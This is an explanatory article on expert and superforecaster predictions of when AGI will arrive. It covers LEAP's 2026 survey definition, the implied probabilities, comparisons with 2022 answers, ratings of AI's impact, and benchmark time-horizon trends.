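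LEAP asked about AGI in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists.

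The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

These dates make AGI sound closer than the experts' answers imply, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall chances are therefore about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and reach 50% somewhere between those years.

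The table compares these implied chances with the answers to the Bostrom question in 2022.

| | AGI by 2050, asked in 2022 | Implied by LEAP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 40% by 2047 |
| Experts | 46% | 40% by 2050 |

The probability that superforecasters gave roughly doubled, while the experts' hardly changed. The definitions differ, and LEAP's broad panel of experts has little in common with the five who answered in 2022, so the experts' figures are almost no evidence of whether individuals changed their minds.

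LEAP's ratings of AI's impact are better evidence of that, because the same people answered twice, nine months apart. Panellists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Both groups' average ratings for 2040 rose, but the superforecasters' rose more, which halved the gap and left them at 7.89 and the experts at 8.06. The level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from 7 in summer 2025 to 8 in spring 2026.

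The superforecasters may have been correcting for the AI results they had underestimated, though the ratings alone cannot show why they moved. But 74% of experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

Other AGI forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. They find the same shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. When forecasts keep moving the same way, forecasters have probably been changing them too little each time.

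Even after their shift, the superforecasters expected a long gap between success on benchmarks and AGI. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks at 80% success was 2028, while their conditional median for AGI was 2047. If the time horizon doubled every 20 months after 2028, the slowest pace their earlier answers implied, AI could by 2047 complete software tasks that take a person about eleven working years. The superforecasters must therefore have expected the trend to slow much further, or thought that AGI under LEAP's definition depends mostly on abilities not tested by software tasks.
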